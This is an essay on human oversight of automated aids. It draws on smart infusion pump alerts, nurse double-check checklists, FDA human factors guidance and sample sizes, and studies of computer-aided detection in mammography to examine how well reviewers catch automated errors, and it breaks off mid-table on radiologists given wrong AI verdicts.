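Soft limits look more useful in records from real wards. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in a neonatal intensive care unit between 2014 and 2016. Staff overrode 79% of the alerts for exceeding a soft maximum, but reprogrammed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after such alerts. Hard limits stopped only 160 attempts, although some of those doses were 7 to 29 times the maximum.

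The pump's records don't show which overrides were wrong, so the override rate has the same weakness as the approval rate for a coding agent's requests. Many of the overrides were probably right, because some babies need a dose above the usual range. A simulation can show which overrides are wrong, but one with only a few wrong doses gives little evidence of how often a soft limit helps over 370,000 infusions. Together, the two results support hard limits for doses that could never be right and soft limits for doses that are merely unusual.

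Nurses who keep seeing pointless warnings may stop reading them, so too many soft limits would defeat their purpose. In the neonatal unit, the total number of alerts was not high, but 17% of the infusions produced most of them, and they clustered around particular patients and drugs. A hospital could therefore remove many pointless warnings by correcting the limits for a few drugs. A product team could look for the same pattern in an AI system's warnings before asking reviewers to pay more attention.

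Even a perfectly tuned limit catches only values that are out of range. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes a survey by Husch and colleagues of a whole hospital that used ordinary pumps. They found 37 infusions running at the wrong rate, or 8% of the total, and 14 with the wrong drug. They estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors. A stand-alone pump doesn't have the doctor's order, so a rate that is wrong for this patient but normal for the drug passes its check. Pumps that connect to the hospital's electronic prescriptions or scan barcodes can make a more useful comparison. Similarly, blocking an AI agent from a list of forbidden actions will stop some disasters, but it won't catch an ordinary action that the user never asked for.

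### Checklists tested with planted errors

Hospitals also have people check pumps. In an outpatient chemotherapy unit in Toronto, a second nurse had to check every portable pump that a colleague had programmed. The second nurse was supposed to copy the pump's settings onto a checklist before looking at the prescription, so that the prescription wouldn't influence the reading. Researchers watched 13 nurses for 30 hours and found that they often looked at the prescription first, partly because the checklist began with the total dose and the duration, which the pump didn't display.

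The researchers rewrote the checklist so that its first six items followed the order of the pump's screens. They also added an instruction to compare the patient's armband with the drug label, and a large "STOP!" with a question about whether the order made sense. Then they planted errors in a simulated clinic. Ten nurses each checked seven pumps with the old checklist and seven with the new one, while actors playing patients and a colleague interrupted them.

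The nurses caught 16 of 20 cases in which the drug was for a different patient when they used the new checklist, compared with 3 of 20 when they used the old one. Both checklists told nurses to compare the drug label with the order but didn't specify which details to compare. The nurses caught about half of the mismatches between the label and the order, with no significant difference between the checklists. They caught none of the orders that were clinically wrong for the patient with either checklist. The general reminder to stop and think had no effect.

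Rearranging the items didn't help nurses catch programming errors either. The researchers concluded that they had only moved the problem to a later step. Nurses copied a wrong value from the pump without knowing what to expect, but when they then compared the prescription with that value, they could see the number the checklist had led them to expect. The same problem could arise when a reviewer records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer and then compares the two.

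The contrast between the armband and the clinical errors is probably the most useful result for AI oversight. Pfeiffer (2020) points out that hospitals use "double checking" for two different activities: comparing prepared drugs with a prescription, which takes attention but little thought, and deciding whether a prescription is right, which takes expertise. A specific instruction helps with the comparison. An interface could turn some AI review into comparison by, for example, placing each number in a generated report next to its source. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the report's argument is sound, and a checklist item such as "Is this reasonable?" is unlikely to improve that judgment.

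People also have to use the checklist. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which doctors, nurses and healthcare assistants prepared and gave an opioid in a room with planted hazards. Only 60% noticed that the patient's wristband didn't match the electronic record, and 55% noticed a documented allergy. The median participant performed one of the seven items in the recommended double check. The Toronto nurses did much better on patient identity with their new checklist, but the researchers had asked them to check pumps. That study was also too short to show whether nurses would still fill in the checklist properly a year later.

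### A risk analysis for an approval screen

The FDA recommends recording all this in a use-related risk analysis, a table with one row for each way a task can go wrong. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) sets out the columns. The table below applies them, one per line, to a hypothetical AI agent that tidies a hospital's patient records. When the agent finds two records that seem to belong to the same person, it asks a records clerk to approve merging them.

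| FDA column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task ID | 4B |
| User task | Approve or reject the agent's request to merge two patient records |
| Possible use error | The clerk approves a merge of records that belong to two different people |
| Hazardous situation | A doctor prescribes from a record that mixes two patients' histories |
| Potential harm | Severe allergic reaction, or treatment for the wrong disease |
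| Severity of harm | Serious injury or death |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk control measures | The software refuses merges if the dates of birth differ, and it keeps both originals so that staff can undo a merge. The screen shows both records side by side and highlights every difference. Approving and rejecting take one click each. The instructions warn about twins. |
| Validation method | Simulated use: clerks work through a realistic queue that includes a request to merge the records of twins with similar first names |

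The clerk's approval counts as a use error even though the agent made the first mistake, because the FDA excludes only results caused by device failure alone. Someone at the manufacturer still has to decide that the approval is a problem for the design team, and might prefer to describe the whole event as an algorithm error with a human safeguard. The row prevents this by listing a separate harm, controls and test for the failure of the safeguard.

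The controls are in the FDA's order of preference. Refusing to merge records with different dates of birth removes many possible errors before a clerk sees them, but it would also block some correct merges, since duplicate records often exist because someone mistyped a detail. The undo function helps only if somebody notices the mistake before a doctor relies on the merged record. The highlighted differences address the remaining cases, and twins are a good test of the highlighting because they share a date of birth and so pass the automatic check.

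A clerk can also reject a correct merge. This error needs its own row because it can leave an allergy listed in only one of a patient's two records, which also endangers the patient. Without this row, the design team could make the validation test look good by encouraging clerks to reject every merge.

### How much fifteen people can show

The FDA bases its minimum of 15 on a study by Faulkner (2003), who had 60 people use a piece of software and then drew samples of different sizes from the results. Samples of 15 people found 97% of the known problems on average, and 90% in the worst case. Samples of five found 86% on average but only 55% in the worst case. The FDA acknowledges that there is no statistically correct sample size, because users and problems differ and nobody knows before a test how likely a given problem is to appear.

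The average hides a weakness with less common problems. If a problem affects a share p of users, the probability that at least one of 15 participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

| Share of users affected | Chance of appearing among 15 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% | 9 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

A test with 15 people is therefore good at finding confusing screens but poor at finding faults that affect one user in a hundred. This suits the FDA's purpose for validation testing, which it describes as mainly qualitative. The test is meant to find which part of the interface led to an error and why, and there is no pass mark for how often the error occurs. Even one participant's error can reveal a fault that the manufacturer should fix.

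AI oversight needs numbers as well. A pump's designers can hope to remove nearly all the serious use errors, but reviewers of AI output will always miss some wrong outputs, and someone has to decide whether they catch enough. Suppose that 15 reviewers each see one planted error and all of them catch it. The lowest true catch rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce 15 catches out of 15 only 5% of the time:

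p¹⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.82

Even if all 15 reviewers in a test catch the error, reviewers could still be missing nearly one error in five. If one of the 15 misses it, the lower bound on the catch rate falls to about 72%. To show with the same confidence that the catch rate is at least 95%, 59 reviewers would all have to catch the error, and a rate of at least 99% would require 299.

Giving each of 15 reviewers 20 planted errors produces 300 decisions and is cheaper than recruiting 300 reviewers, but one careless reviewer can account for many of the misses. A session with 20 errors also makes errors seem common, so the catch rate may be much higher than in a job where one output in 200 is wrong.

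One of the FDA's examples shows how a test can mislead in the other direction. A participant doesn't check a component's expiry date and later explains that they didn't expect the components in a test to have expired. The FDA classes this as an artefact of the test and calls for no redesign. That may be right for a component in a laboratory, but a reviewer who misses a planted AI error and says "I didn't expect it to be wrong" is describing how people also miss errors at work. A manufacturer that dismissed such cases as artefacts would lose the evidence of automation bias.

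Both kinds of test are worth running, the formative one first. A formative test with a few reviewers can reveal that the evidence is hidden behind a tab or that nobody understands the warning. Measuring the catch rate before fixing these faults would waste a large sample on an interface that is about to change.

### A model that keeps changing

Validation requires a final design. A pump's interface may stay the same for years, but an AI system's developer may replace the model every few months without changing the interface. The FDA's companion guidance, which applies to submissions from August 1, 2026, covers a similar case.

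The guidance sorts submissions into three categories. A modified device with no change to its interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling falls into Category 1 and needs only a conclusion and a short summary. If any of these has changed but no critical task is added or affected, the device falls into Category 2, and the manufacturer explains why no new test is necessary. Category 3 requires a full report with a validation test. Fiala and Maiorana illustrate this with an implantable infusion pump. A larger drug reservoir, with new labelling but the same programming, puts the pump in Category 2. Replacing the programming device's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen puts it in Category 3.

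Under the 2022 draft, every device with a new or affected critical task went into Category 3. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that the final version adds a question about the interface's history of use, its complexity and whether the existing risk controls are adequate. Manufacturers can now use the answers to argue that they need no new test data. Strochlic (2026), in *Key Updates in the Final FDA Guidance*, welcomes this as formal acceptance of arguments that her consultancy had already used successfully. Lenz is less sure that the change will reduce testing, since FDA reviewers usually expect to see the results of human factors studies and the new submission form raises the subject in every review.

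One of the FDA's examples of Category 1 is software that detects lesions in the gut. The manufacturer improves the detection algorithm but leaves the interface as it was, so it submits no new human factors test data. This is reasonable for the doctor's ability to read the display, which hasn't changed, but less reasonable for the doctor's ability to catch the software's mistakes. A better algorithm makes fewer errors, so the doctor has less reason to expect them and less practice at spotting them. The remaining errors may also be of a different kind.

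Fiala and Maiorana stress that the category determines only what goes into the submission, not how much testing the manufacturer should do. They also stress that manufacturers should update the risk analysis as they discover new risks, and acknowledge that AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as a complex interface. If a new version of the model fails more or less often, or in different ways, a manufacturer could reasonably treat that as a change to the reviewer's task and repeat the test with planted errors typical of the new version.

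The difficulty is the number of reviewers required. Suppose that reviewers caught 80% of planted errors with the old model and catch 60% with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, the manufacturer would need about 80 reviewers for each version, each checking work with one planted error. A test with 15 people per update would usually fail to detect the drop.

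## Computer-aided detection in mammography from 1998 to 2015

Fifteen reviewers are too few to measure a catch rate precisely, but screening mammography produces enough cases to attempt it. Radiologists read breast X-rays of women without symptoms and decide which women to recall for further tests. About 5 in 1,000 screened women are diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. From 1998, American radiologists could use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas of the image. Registries that link mammograms to later diagnoses let researchers compare hundreds of thousands of readings with and without CAD.

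CAD errs either by marking healthy tissue, so the radiologist has to dismiss the mark, or by leaving a cancer unmarked, so the radiologist has to find it without help. Radiologists were very good at dismissing false marks, but it was harder to establish whether they still found the unmarked cancers.

### Read first, then look at the marks

A radiologist can miss a cancer by not noticing it, or by noticing it and judging it harmless. The designers of CAD meant it to help only with noticing. The FDA (1998) approval record for R2 Technology's ImageChecker describes marks that draw the radiologist's attention to suspicious areas after the initial reading.

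The radiologist first reads the images without looking at the marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) and decides what looks suspicious. The radiologist then looks at the marks, re-examines the original image at each marked place and decides whether it justifies a recall. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, adds that radiologists must not disregard a finding because CAD did not mark it.

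Apart from chance, radiologists can find fewer cancers with CAD than without it only if they break this procedure's rule about unmarked findings or do their first reading less carefully than they would without CAD.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, describe two measures to discourage misuse of a CAD tool on trial in Britain. The tool showed its marks on low-resolution copies of the films, and trainers told users emphatically that it was not a diagnostic system. But reading the films and the marks together is faster, and Strigini and colleagues point out that nothing necessarily stops a reader from doing so, perhaps unconsciously.

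### Approval and payment before evidence from practice

The early evidence for CAD came mostly from selected cases. In a retrospective study from 2000, summarised in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists had missed 21% of cancers, and CAD could have cut those misses by an estimated 77%. Researchers made such estimates by checking whether CAD marked the cancers that radiologists had overlooked. This assumes that radiologists would have recognised each correct mark among the false ones, and that CAD would not have changed their reading in any other way.

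In 2001, Freer and Ulissey published a study of 12,860 women in one breast centre. The radiologist recorded a decision without CAD, then looked at its marks and recorded another. The radiologists found 41 cancers alone and another 8 with the marks, a gain of 19.5%, while the share of women recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. They rejected 97.4% of the marks. This design could hardly have shown any harm from CAD, because the radiologists saw the marks only after recording their first decision. Radiologists who know that researchers will examine their first reading also have a good reason to do it properly.

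CAD spread quickly once insurers paid for it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that American radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. By then, Congress had required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to cover CAD, and in 2002 Medicare increased the payment. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Medicare eventually paid about $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year.

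### Three large comparisons

In 2007, nine years after the approval, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a large study of accuracy in ordinary practice. They analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted the ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002. There, specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity, here the share of women with cancer whom radiologists recalled (a hit rate, not d′), rose from 80.4% to 84.0%. Only 156 women had cancer in the period with CAD, so this rise could easily have been chance. Fenton and colleagues estimated that finding one additional cancer with CAD meant recalling about 157 more women and performing about 15 more biopsies.

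Ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 28.1% to 37.4% of the cancers found. This growth is still confined to the milk ducts and tends to develop slowly, if at all. CAD is good at marking the tiny calcium deposits that often accompany it. Finding such growths early may save some lives, though probably fewer than finding the same number of invasive cancers.

Fenton's second study, from 2011, covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities in seven states, according to MDedge's *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy*. Twenty-five of the facilities adopted CAD. The odds that a radiologist would correctly clear a woman without cancer were 13% lower with CAD, and the odds that a recalled woman had cancer were 11% lower. Fenton told Diagnostic Imaging that radiologists found cancers at a similar stage and size with or without the software.

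Lehman and colleagues then studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD, the gap in sensitivity was wider, at 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Their adjusted odds of recalling a woman with cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). In an editorial on the study, reported by Imaging Technology News (2015), Fenton argued that Medicare should stop paying for CAD.

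Signal detection theory helps explain how these results differ. Here the signal is a cancer, and a recall counts as a detection. The table includes one experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, in which 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had originally been read as negative. Thirty-one were from women who were found to have cancer before their next screening. Each cell gives the figure without CAD, then with it. The values of d′ and c are rough because they come from group averages.

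| Comparison | Women with cancer recalled | Women without cancer recalled | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment with 19 radiologists | 32.2% → 42.1% | 16.9% → 23.9% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.71 → 0.45 |
| Fenton 2007, seven facilities | 80.4% → 84.0% | 9.8% → 12.8% | 2.15 → 2.13 | 0.22 → 0.07 |
| Lehman, all radiologists | 87.3% → 85.3% | 8.6% → 8.4% | 2.51 → 2.43 | 0.11 → 0.16 |
| Lehman, 107 who read both ways | 89.6% → 83.3% | 10.4% → 9.3% | 2.52 → 2.29 | 0.00 → 0.18 |

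In the experiment, 17 of the 19 radiologists found more cancers with CAD, but d′ hardly changed. The radiologists had become more willing to recall women, and they could probably have found about as many extra cancers by recalling more women without any software. The raw figures from Fenton's seven facilities show the same pattern, but his adjusted comparison across all 43 facilities found significantly lower overall accuracy with CAD.

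The radiologists in Lehman's study did not recall more women when they used CAD. By then they may have learned to ignore most of the marks and started to feel reassured by images without any. The registry figures don't show whether this happened, but it would explain why the threshold for recall rose rather than fell.

### Objections to the registry studies

None of the three studies randomly assigned mammograms to CAD. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may have used CAD for the harder cases, although they adjusted for differences such as the woman's age and the time since her last mammogram. Comparing the same radiologists with and without CAD accounts for differences in skill between radiologists, but not for differences between the clinics where they worked.

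The result for the 107 radiologists is also less certain than the study's size suggests. They read a median of 93% of their mammograms with CAD and only 45,990 mammograms without it. At the study's overall cancer rate, those 45,990 would include about 230 cancers, so the six-percentage-point gap amounts to roughly 15 cancers. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis. The lack of any overall benefit is much better established than the harm.

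A second objection is that radiologists need time to get used to new software. The seven facilities in Fenton's study had used CAD for an average of only 18 months by 2002. But leaving out the first three months at each facility did not change his results much. Lehman and colleagues still found no benefit after leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD. Their study also used digital images, which addresses the complaint that the earlier results applied only to film.

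Cole and colleagues (2014) avoided comparing different patients by having radiologists read the same cases with and without CAD. Two groups, of 14 and 15 radiologists, each read 300 cases, according to Health Imaging's *Evaluating CAD*. Cole's team concluded that CAD's marks had no overall effect on the radiologists' interpretations. This counts against the idea that CAD generally makes radiologists worse, but it also gives insurers no reason to pay for CAD.

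The best evidence for CAD comes from CADET II, a randomised British trial. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* reports that one expert with CAD performed as well as two readers without it. Double reading is standard in many European countries and finds 4% to 14% more cancers than single reading, so CAD presumably helped. The trial did not compare a reader using CAD with the same reader working alone, which was the choice most American clinics faced.

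These results may not conflict as much as they seem to. Fenton and colleagues suggested that radiologists in ordinary practice follow the instructions for CAD less strictly than radiologists in trials do. If so, CAD could help under supervision but be useless in a busy clinic. A better detection algorithm wouldn't necessarily fix that.

### A test set full of missed cancers

To study what happens when CAD fails, researchers need cancers that it missed, but most test sets contain few of them. Paul Taylor and colleagues ran a British trial in which 50 radiologists and other trained readers judged 180 cases with and without the ImageChecker, a CAD system. They found no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity. Only about 16 of the 60 cancers in the trial lacked a correct mark from the ImageChecker.

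For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues put together a new set of 60 cases, half of them with cancer. CAD had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong places. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial judged the cases with CAD. The researchers did not tell them about the misses, and made the set look like a continuation of the trial. The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, which was so low that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers, who worked without CAD and recalled 68%.

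| Type of case | Number of cases | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, false marks | 12 | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 94% | 88% |

The third row comes closest to measuring how often readers caught CAD's silent errors, the cancers it failed to mark. Readers who could see that CAD had marked nothing found less than half as many of these cancers as readers who had only the films.

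The researchers had not planned the second experiment when they ran the first, so they couldn't randomly assign readers to the two groups. The group with CAD had twelve radiologists and the group without had only six, although this should if anything have favoured the group with CAD. It is more worrying that readers without CAD also did better on the correctly marked cancers, where CAD should have helped. That difference of nine percentage points was not statistically significant. But if it reflects a general difference between the groups, subtracting it leaves about 16 of the 25 points for the unmarked cancers and only 4 of the 13 for the wrongly marked ones.

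After six experienced readers re-examined the films knowing where each cancer was, Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the cancers were probably undetectable. When those six were excluded, readers found 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it. The difference was still statistically significant, but only five unmarked cancers remained.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which a missing mark could mislead readers. They may search an unmarked image less thoroughly, which is an omission error like those of the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Or they may notice something ambiguous and decide it's harmless because it isn't marked, which the official procedure forbids. Either way, readers would recall fewer women with cancer and fewer without it, as they did here, so we can't tell from their decisions alone which happened. The distinction matters because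 telling readers never to withdraw a suspicion doesn't help if they didn't notice anything suspicious.

The readers' behaviour was understandable given what they had seen before. In each of the trial's three sets, one or two of the cases without marks had cancer and six to eleven did not. In the new set, 9 of the 27 cases without marks had cancer. Readers seem to have had trouble noticing the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

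Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and colleagues. When CAD did not mark a visible growth without calcium deposits, radiologists in that study were significantly less likely to judge it abnormal.

### Opposite effects on different readers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, went back to Taylor's trial to see what its null result might conceal. The data suited this purpose because every reader had judged every case both ways, in random order. They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's ability, also without CAD, as

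sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect reader scores 1, and someone who recalls women at random scores about 0. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how the probability of recalling a cancer depended on its difficulty and the reader's ability, once with CAD and once without. The difference between the two estimates is the effect of CAD.

With CAD, the 44 less able readers' sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or roughly 32 more correct recalls out of 1,980 decisions. The six ablest readers' sensitivity for the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), or roughly 13 fewer correct recalls out of 90. The two effects largely disappear when the results are averaged over all readers and cancers.

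The loss among the strongest readers could be partly a statistical illusion. Povyakalo and colleagues picked out those readers by their scores without CAD, and people who score unusually high on one test tend to score lower on the next because their luck doesn't last. Without CAD, the six had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for everyone else. A fall of 14.5 points put them at about 26%, close to the others, which is roughly what we would expect if their lead had been luck. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely, because readers' ability scores had no significant correlation with their sensitivity. But they chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing the results, and they call the analysis exploratory. A new trial would have to classify the readers first, using a separate set of cases.

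The analysis established more firmly that CAD and people struggled with the same cancers. CAD correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, where readers most needed help.

### When the reader and the software both miss

Strigini and colleagues treat the reader and CAD as two components of one system, as an engineer would treat a pump and its backup. If the reader follows the official procedure, a cancer goes unnoticed only when both fail to detect it:

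P(both miss) = P(CAD misses) × P(reader misses, given that CAD misses)

The last term equals the reader's overall miss rate only if the reader's misses are independent of CAD's. Suppose that CAD misses 20% of cancers and a reader working alone misses 25%. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same 5% of cancers. But if the reader misses half of the cancers that CAD leaves unmarked, both miss 10%. Strigini and colleagues write this difference as a covariance, which is positive when the cancers that are hard for CAD are also hard for people. This can happen even if CAD doesn't influence the reader at all.

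Freer and Ulissey's study counted only cancers that the radiologists or CAD had found, so it could not show how many both had missed. Both found 32 cancers, the radiologists alone found 9, and CAD alone marked 8. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to have missed about two more cancers (8 × 9 / 32). If they tended to miss the same cancers, the number could have been much higher.

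Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would make their own judgment independently of the marks, so they proposed a more general formula for the reader's final decision:

P(reader misses) = P(CAD marks) × P(reader misses, given a mark) + P(CAD misses) × P(reader misses, given no mark)

Here "marks" means that CAD correctly marks the cancer. In the formula, CAD can help the reader when it is right and mislead the reader when it is wrong. In the table below, the same reader sees 100 cancers, of which CAD correctly marks 80. The figures are invented, although the 80% miss rate in the last row is close to that of Alberdi's readers for unmarked cancers.

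| How the reader works | Missed of 80 marked cancers | Missed of 20 unmarked cancers | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without seeing the marks | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Follows the procedure and acts on every correct mark | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Acts on some correct marks and is reassured when there are none | 9 | 16 | 25 |

A trial that compared the first row with the last would find that CAD had no effect on sensitivity, even though the catch rate for unmarked cancers fell from 50% to 20%. Equal or even somewhat better average performance with an AI system is therefore weak evidence that people catch its errors. Pooling all of CAD's errors into one catch rate would be just as misleading. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, even on an optimistic view of CAD, radiologists have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer they find. A radiologist who rejected every mark and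 overlooked every unmarked cancer would therefore have a catch rate close to 100%.

Improving the software doesn't necessarily help much either. In a numerical example, Strigini and colleagues assume that 90% of cancers are easy and 10% difficult, and that a reader using CAD misses 18.9% of them. If CAD missed only a tenth as many of the easy cancers as before, the reader would still miss 18.7%, because readers usually find those cancers anyway. The same improvement on the difficult cancers would lower the figure to 17.1%. Even if CAD marked every cancer, the reader would miss 16.6% by misjudging what it had marked. These figures assume that readers behave the same way after the improvement, but Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may pay less attention once they notice that CAD has become more reliable.

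Researchers could measure the catch rate directly with about 39,000 mammograms read with CAD and 39,000 read without. With 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms and a CAD miss rate of 20%, there is one unmarked cancer in every 1,000 mammograms. Each group would therefore include about 39 unmarked cancers, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 20%. At the same miss rate, the mammograms read with CAD in Lehman's study would have included about 500 unmarked cancers. But neither Lehman nor Fenton reported results separately for cancers that CAD had marked and cancers that it had missed.

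## When and how AI findings are shown to mammogram readers

The registry studies compared reading with CAD to reading without it, so they could not show whether a different display would have worked better. Experiments can vary the display. In the simplest design, the marks appear together with the mammogram. In a search-first design, the software withholds the marks until the reader has searched the image and made a decision, which is the order radiologists were supposed to follow under the official CAD procedure. In an on-request design, readers see marks only if they ask for them.

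### Marks at once, after a search or on request

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested all three designs on students with no medical training. She pasted cancers onto normal mammograms and taught the students to recognise them. Each student then judged 1,000 mammograms per design, 100 of which had a cancer. Of those 100 cancers, 60 had a red box in the right place, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the mammograms without cancer also had a box.

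| Experiment and design | Cancers missed | Healthy images judged to have cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, marks at once | 26% | 30% |
| Experiment 1, marks on request | 32% | 17% |
| Experiment 2, marks at once | 29% | no significant difference between designs |
| Experiment 2, search first | 21% | no significant difference between designs |

When the marks were optional, students asked for them on only 34% of the images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. A basic weakness of on-request help is that people ask for it when they are in doubt, and someone who has overlooked a cancer has no reason to doubt. But not asking protected the students from false marks, which probably explains their lower rate of false alarms. Boredom may partly explain why they asked so rarely, since 14% of the responses in that experiment were too fast or too slow to count, nearly all of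 them faster than a fifth of a second.

Searching before seeing the marks reduced misses, mostly among cancers with a mark in the wrong place. It made no significant difference for cancers without a mark. But students who searched first missed 11% of correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% when the marks appeared from the start. Kunar suggests that people who have already given an answer are more willing to dismiss a mark that contradicts it.

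Whether search-first helps therefore depends on how often the software errs. In this test, it failed to mark 40% of the cancers correctly. Kunar's averages imply that the students would miss equally many cancers with either design if the software correctly marked between 74% and 85% of them. The figure is 74% if her averages weight the three kinds of cancer image equally, and 85% if they weight each kind by its number of images. Both figures assume that the software's errors stay evenly split between misplaced and missing marks. With software more accurate than that, these students would have missed fewer cancers if they had seen the marks from the start.

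It is hard to say how much of this applies to radiologists. The students took 1.25 seconds on average for their first answer and half a second for their second, so they almost certainly didn't search again after seeing the marks. They also only had to say whether there was a cancer, not where it was, so a student who believed a misplaced mark was scored as having found the real cancer elsewhere in the image.

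On-request designs have done better in studies with more experienced readers. In 2010, Samulski and colleagues had a mixed group of radiologists and non-radiologists click on suspicious spots to check whether CAD had marked them, and reported that the group detected more masses. Kunar cites a later comparison by Hupse and colleagues in which on-request marks helped readers find masses more than automatic marks did, although cancers were common in that study and readers saw some mammograms more than once. Because readers have to notice a spot before they can click on it, this design mainly helps them judge what they have noticed and does little to help them find the overlooked cancers that CAD was introduced to catch.

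Search-first may also have a drawback, because readers who know that marks are coming might search less carefully. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues (2019), in which people expecting CAD marks looked at less of the image on their first pass than people who had no CAD. She considers her own results evidence against this worry. But she compared search-first with showing the marks immediately, so the students' first search could still have been worse than a search without CAD.

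AI that is mostly right also changes where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 12 breast screening radiologists. Hall (2025) reports that they read 150 mammograms and that their overall accuracy, measured across all possible thresholds, was 4% higher with AI. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they looked at suspicious regions for 5.4 seconds with AI and 4.4 without, while the share of the breast they looked at directly fell from 11.1% to 9.5%. This narrower focus helps if the AI has marked the cancer, but it makes an unmarked cancer easier to miss. Gommers and colleagues are now running more reader studies to find the best time to show the AI's findings.

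Until those results are in, search-first remains the cautious choice for radiologists. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI output, which he considers the easiest available protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. It is easy only if radiologists do a full first reading anyway. In a clinic that bought the software to save time, the first reading is the step that takes the most time.

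### Warnings and accuracy figures

A hospital can change what it tells readers about CAD even if it can't change the display. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that what people are told about CAD affects how much they over-rely on it. Kunar's laboratory tested this in 2023, again with people who had no medical training. A mild warning that CAD could cause them to miss a cancer had no effect on misses or false alarms.

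A much blunter warning told participants that the marks were often incorrect and that they should ignore them. When half of the images contained a cancer, people who got this warning missed fewer of the cancers with misplaced marks and raised fewer false alarms than people who had been urged to use the marks. They found correctly marked cancers as often. When only one image in ten contained a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. It didn't help people find unmarked cancers at either rate. No group got neutral instructions, so some of the difference may have come from the encouragement causing errors rather than the warning preventing them.

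In 2024, Kunar and colleagues reported that telling people the aid's accuracy worsened their performance. An overall accuracy figure doesn't help a reader decide which mark is wrong, and a high figure may increase trust in all of them.

A reliability estimate for each mammogram would be more useful, if it could be trusted. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that gives readers this kind of information. Researchers presented it at the Radiological Society of North America's conference and reported a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, which means that about 5% of the women who got a negative result had cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than 5% of all women have cancer, so the test cases must have contained a far higher share of cancers. Neither figure shows whether readers catch more of the AI's errors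 when they see a reliability estimate.

### Radiologists given a wrong verdict

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known experiment on radiologists and wrong AI advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. They saw a suggested grade for each mammogram that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

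| Experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
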